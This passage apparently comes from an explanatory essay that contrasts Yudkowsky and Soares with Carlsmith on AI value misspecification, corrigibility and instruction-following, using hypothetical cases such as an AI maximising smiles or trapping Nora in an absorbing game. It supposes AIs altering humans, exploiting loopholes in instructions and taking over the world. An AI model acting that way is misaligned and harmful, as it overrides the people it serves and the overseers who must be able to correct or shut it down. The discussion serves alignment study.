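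An AI's other preferences could also distort its preference about people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them to suit its tastes, as the humanoids do to their inventor.

A larger weight on wellbeing would have saved the residents in the city example, but increasing the weight does not help if the AI values the wrong thing. An AI that cared more about smiles would work harder to produce them.

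Yudkowsky and Soares present these futures as illustrations and don't expect an AI to care even this much. They also accept that developers would not have to list every human value, because an AI could in theory have the goal of doing what people mean, or what they would mean if they were wiser, which resembles coherent extrapolated volition. But they doubt that current training methods could reliably produce such a goal, and they think it matters more that an AI lets people correct it.

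### Room for error in following instructions

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, accepts that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong values could leave a future with almost nothing that humans value. He concludes that developers should not build an AI whose values have to be perfect. Even an AI with perfect values might take over the world to improve it, and he does not want that. He wants an AI that follows instructions safely, which includes letting people switch it off or change its values.

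Such an AI would mainly need to reject certain actions. Carlsmith compares it to a person who refuses to lie now even if her honesty will lead her to tell five lies later. She is not trying to minimise the total number of lies. Likewise, the AI would obey an instruction to shut down even though it could not follow any instructions afterwards.

Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error. Image-recognition software identifies cats differently from how people do, and it can misclassify an altered picture that would fool nobody, yet it may still be reliable enough to use. An AI might similarly have a slightly odd concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". The difference would be catastrophic only if it led to disaster in a situation the AI actually encountered.

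An AI that searches for the future with the highest happiness score will tend to find plans where its concept of happiness is wrong, while an AI that checks whether Nora has agreed to an action has less reason to seek out cases where its concept of agreement fails.

That advantage shrinks when the instruction is ambitious. If Nora asks the AI to make her as happy as possible over the next ten years without drugs, it may look for the closest substitute she hasn't ruled out, such as a game so absorbing that she stops eating. Carlsmith regards this as perhaps the main difficulty with his approach. Another difficulty is how reluctant the AI should be to override her. If its reluctance is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, and if it is too strong, the AI may be so cautious about overriding her that it hardly helps.

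Carlsmith's optimism rests partly on how well current models behave in unfamiliar situations. The fish-recipe model passed ordinary tests, which is a reason for caution about that evidence. He also doesn't claim that his approach would be safe for long. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power, and hopes that less advanced AIs could first help researchers find a better approach.

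An obedient AI would also leave the decision about the drug to whoever gave it instructions. If Nora gave them, she could ask for the drug, refuse it, or tell the AI to find her a choir. If her son gave them, or a government that wanted a contented population, she would be protected only by limits on the AI that they couldn't remove.
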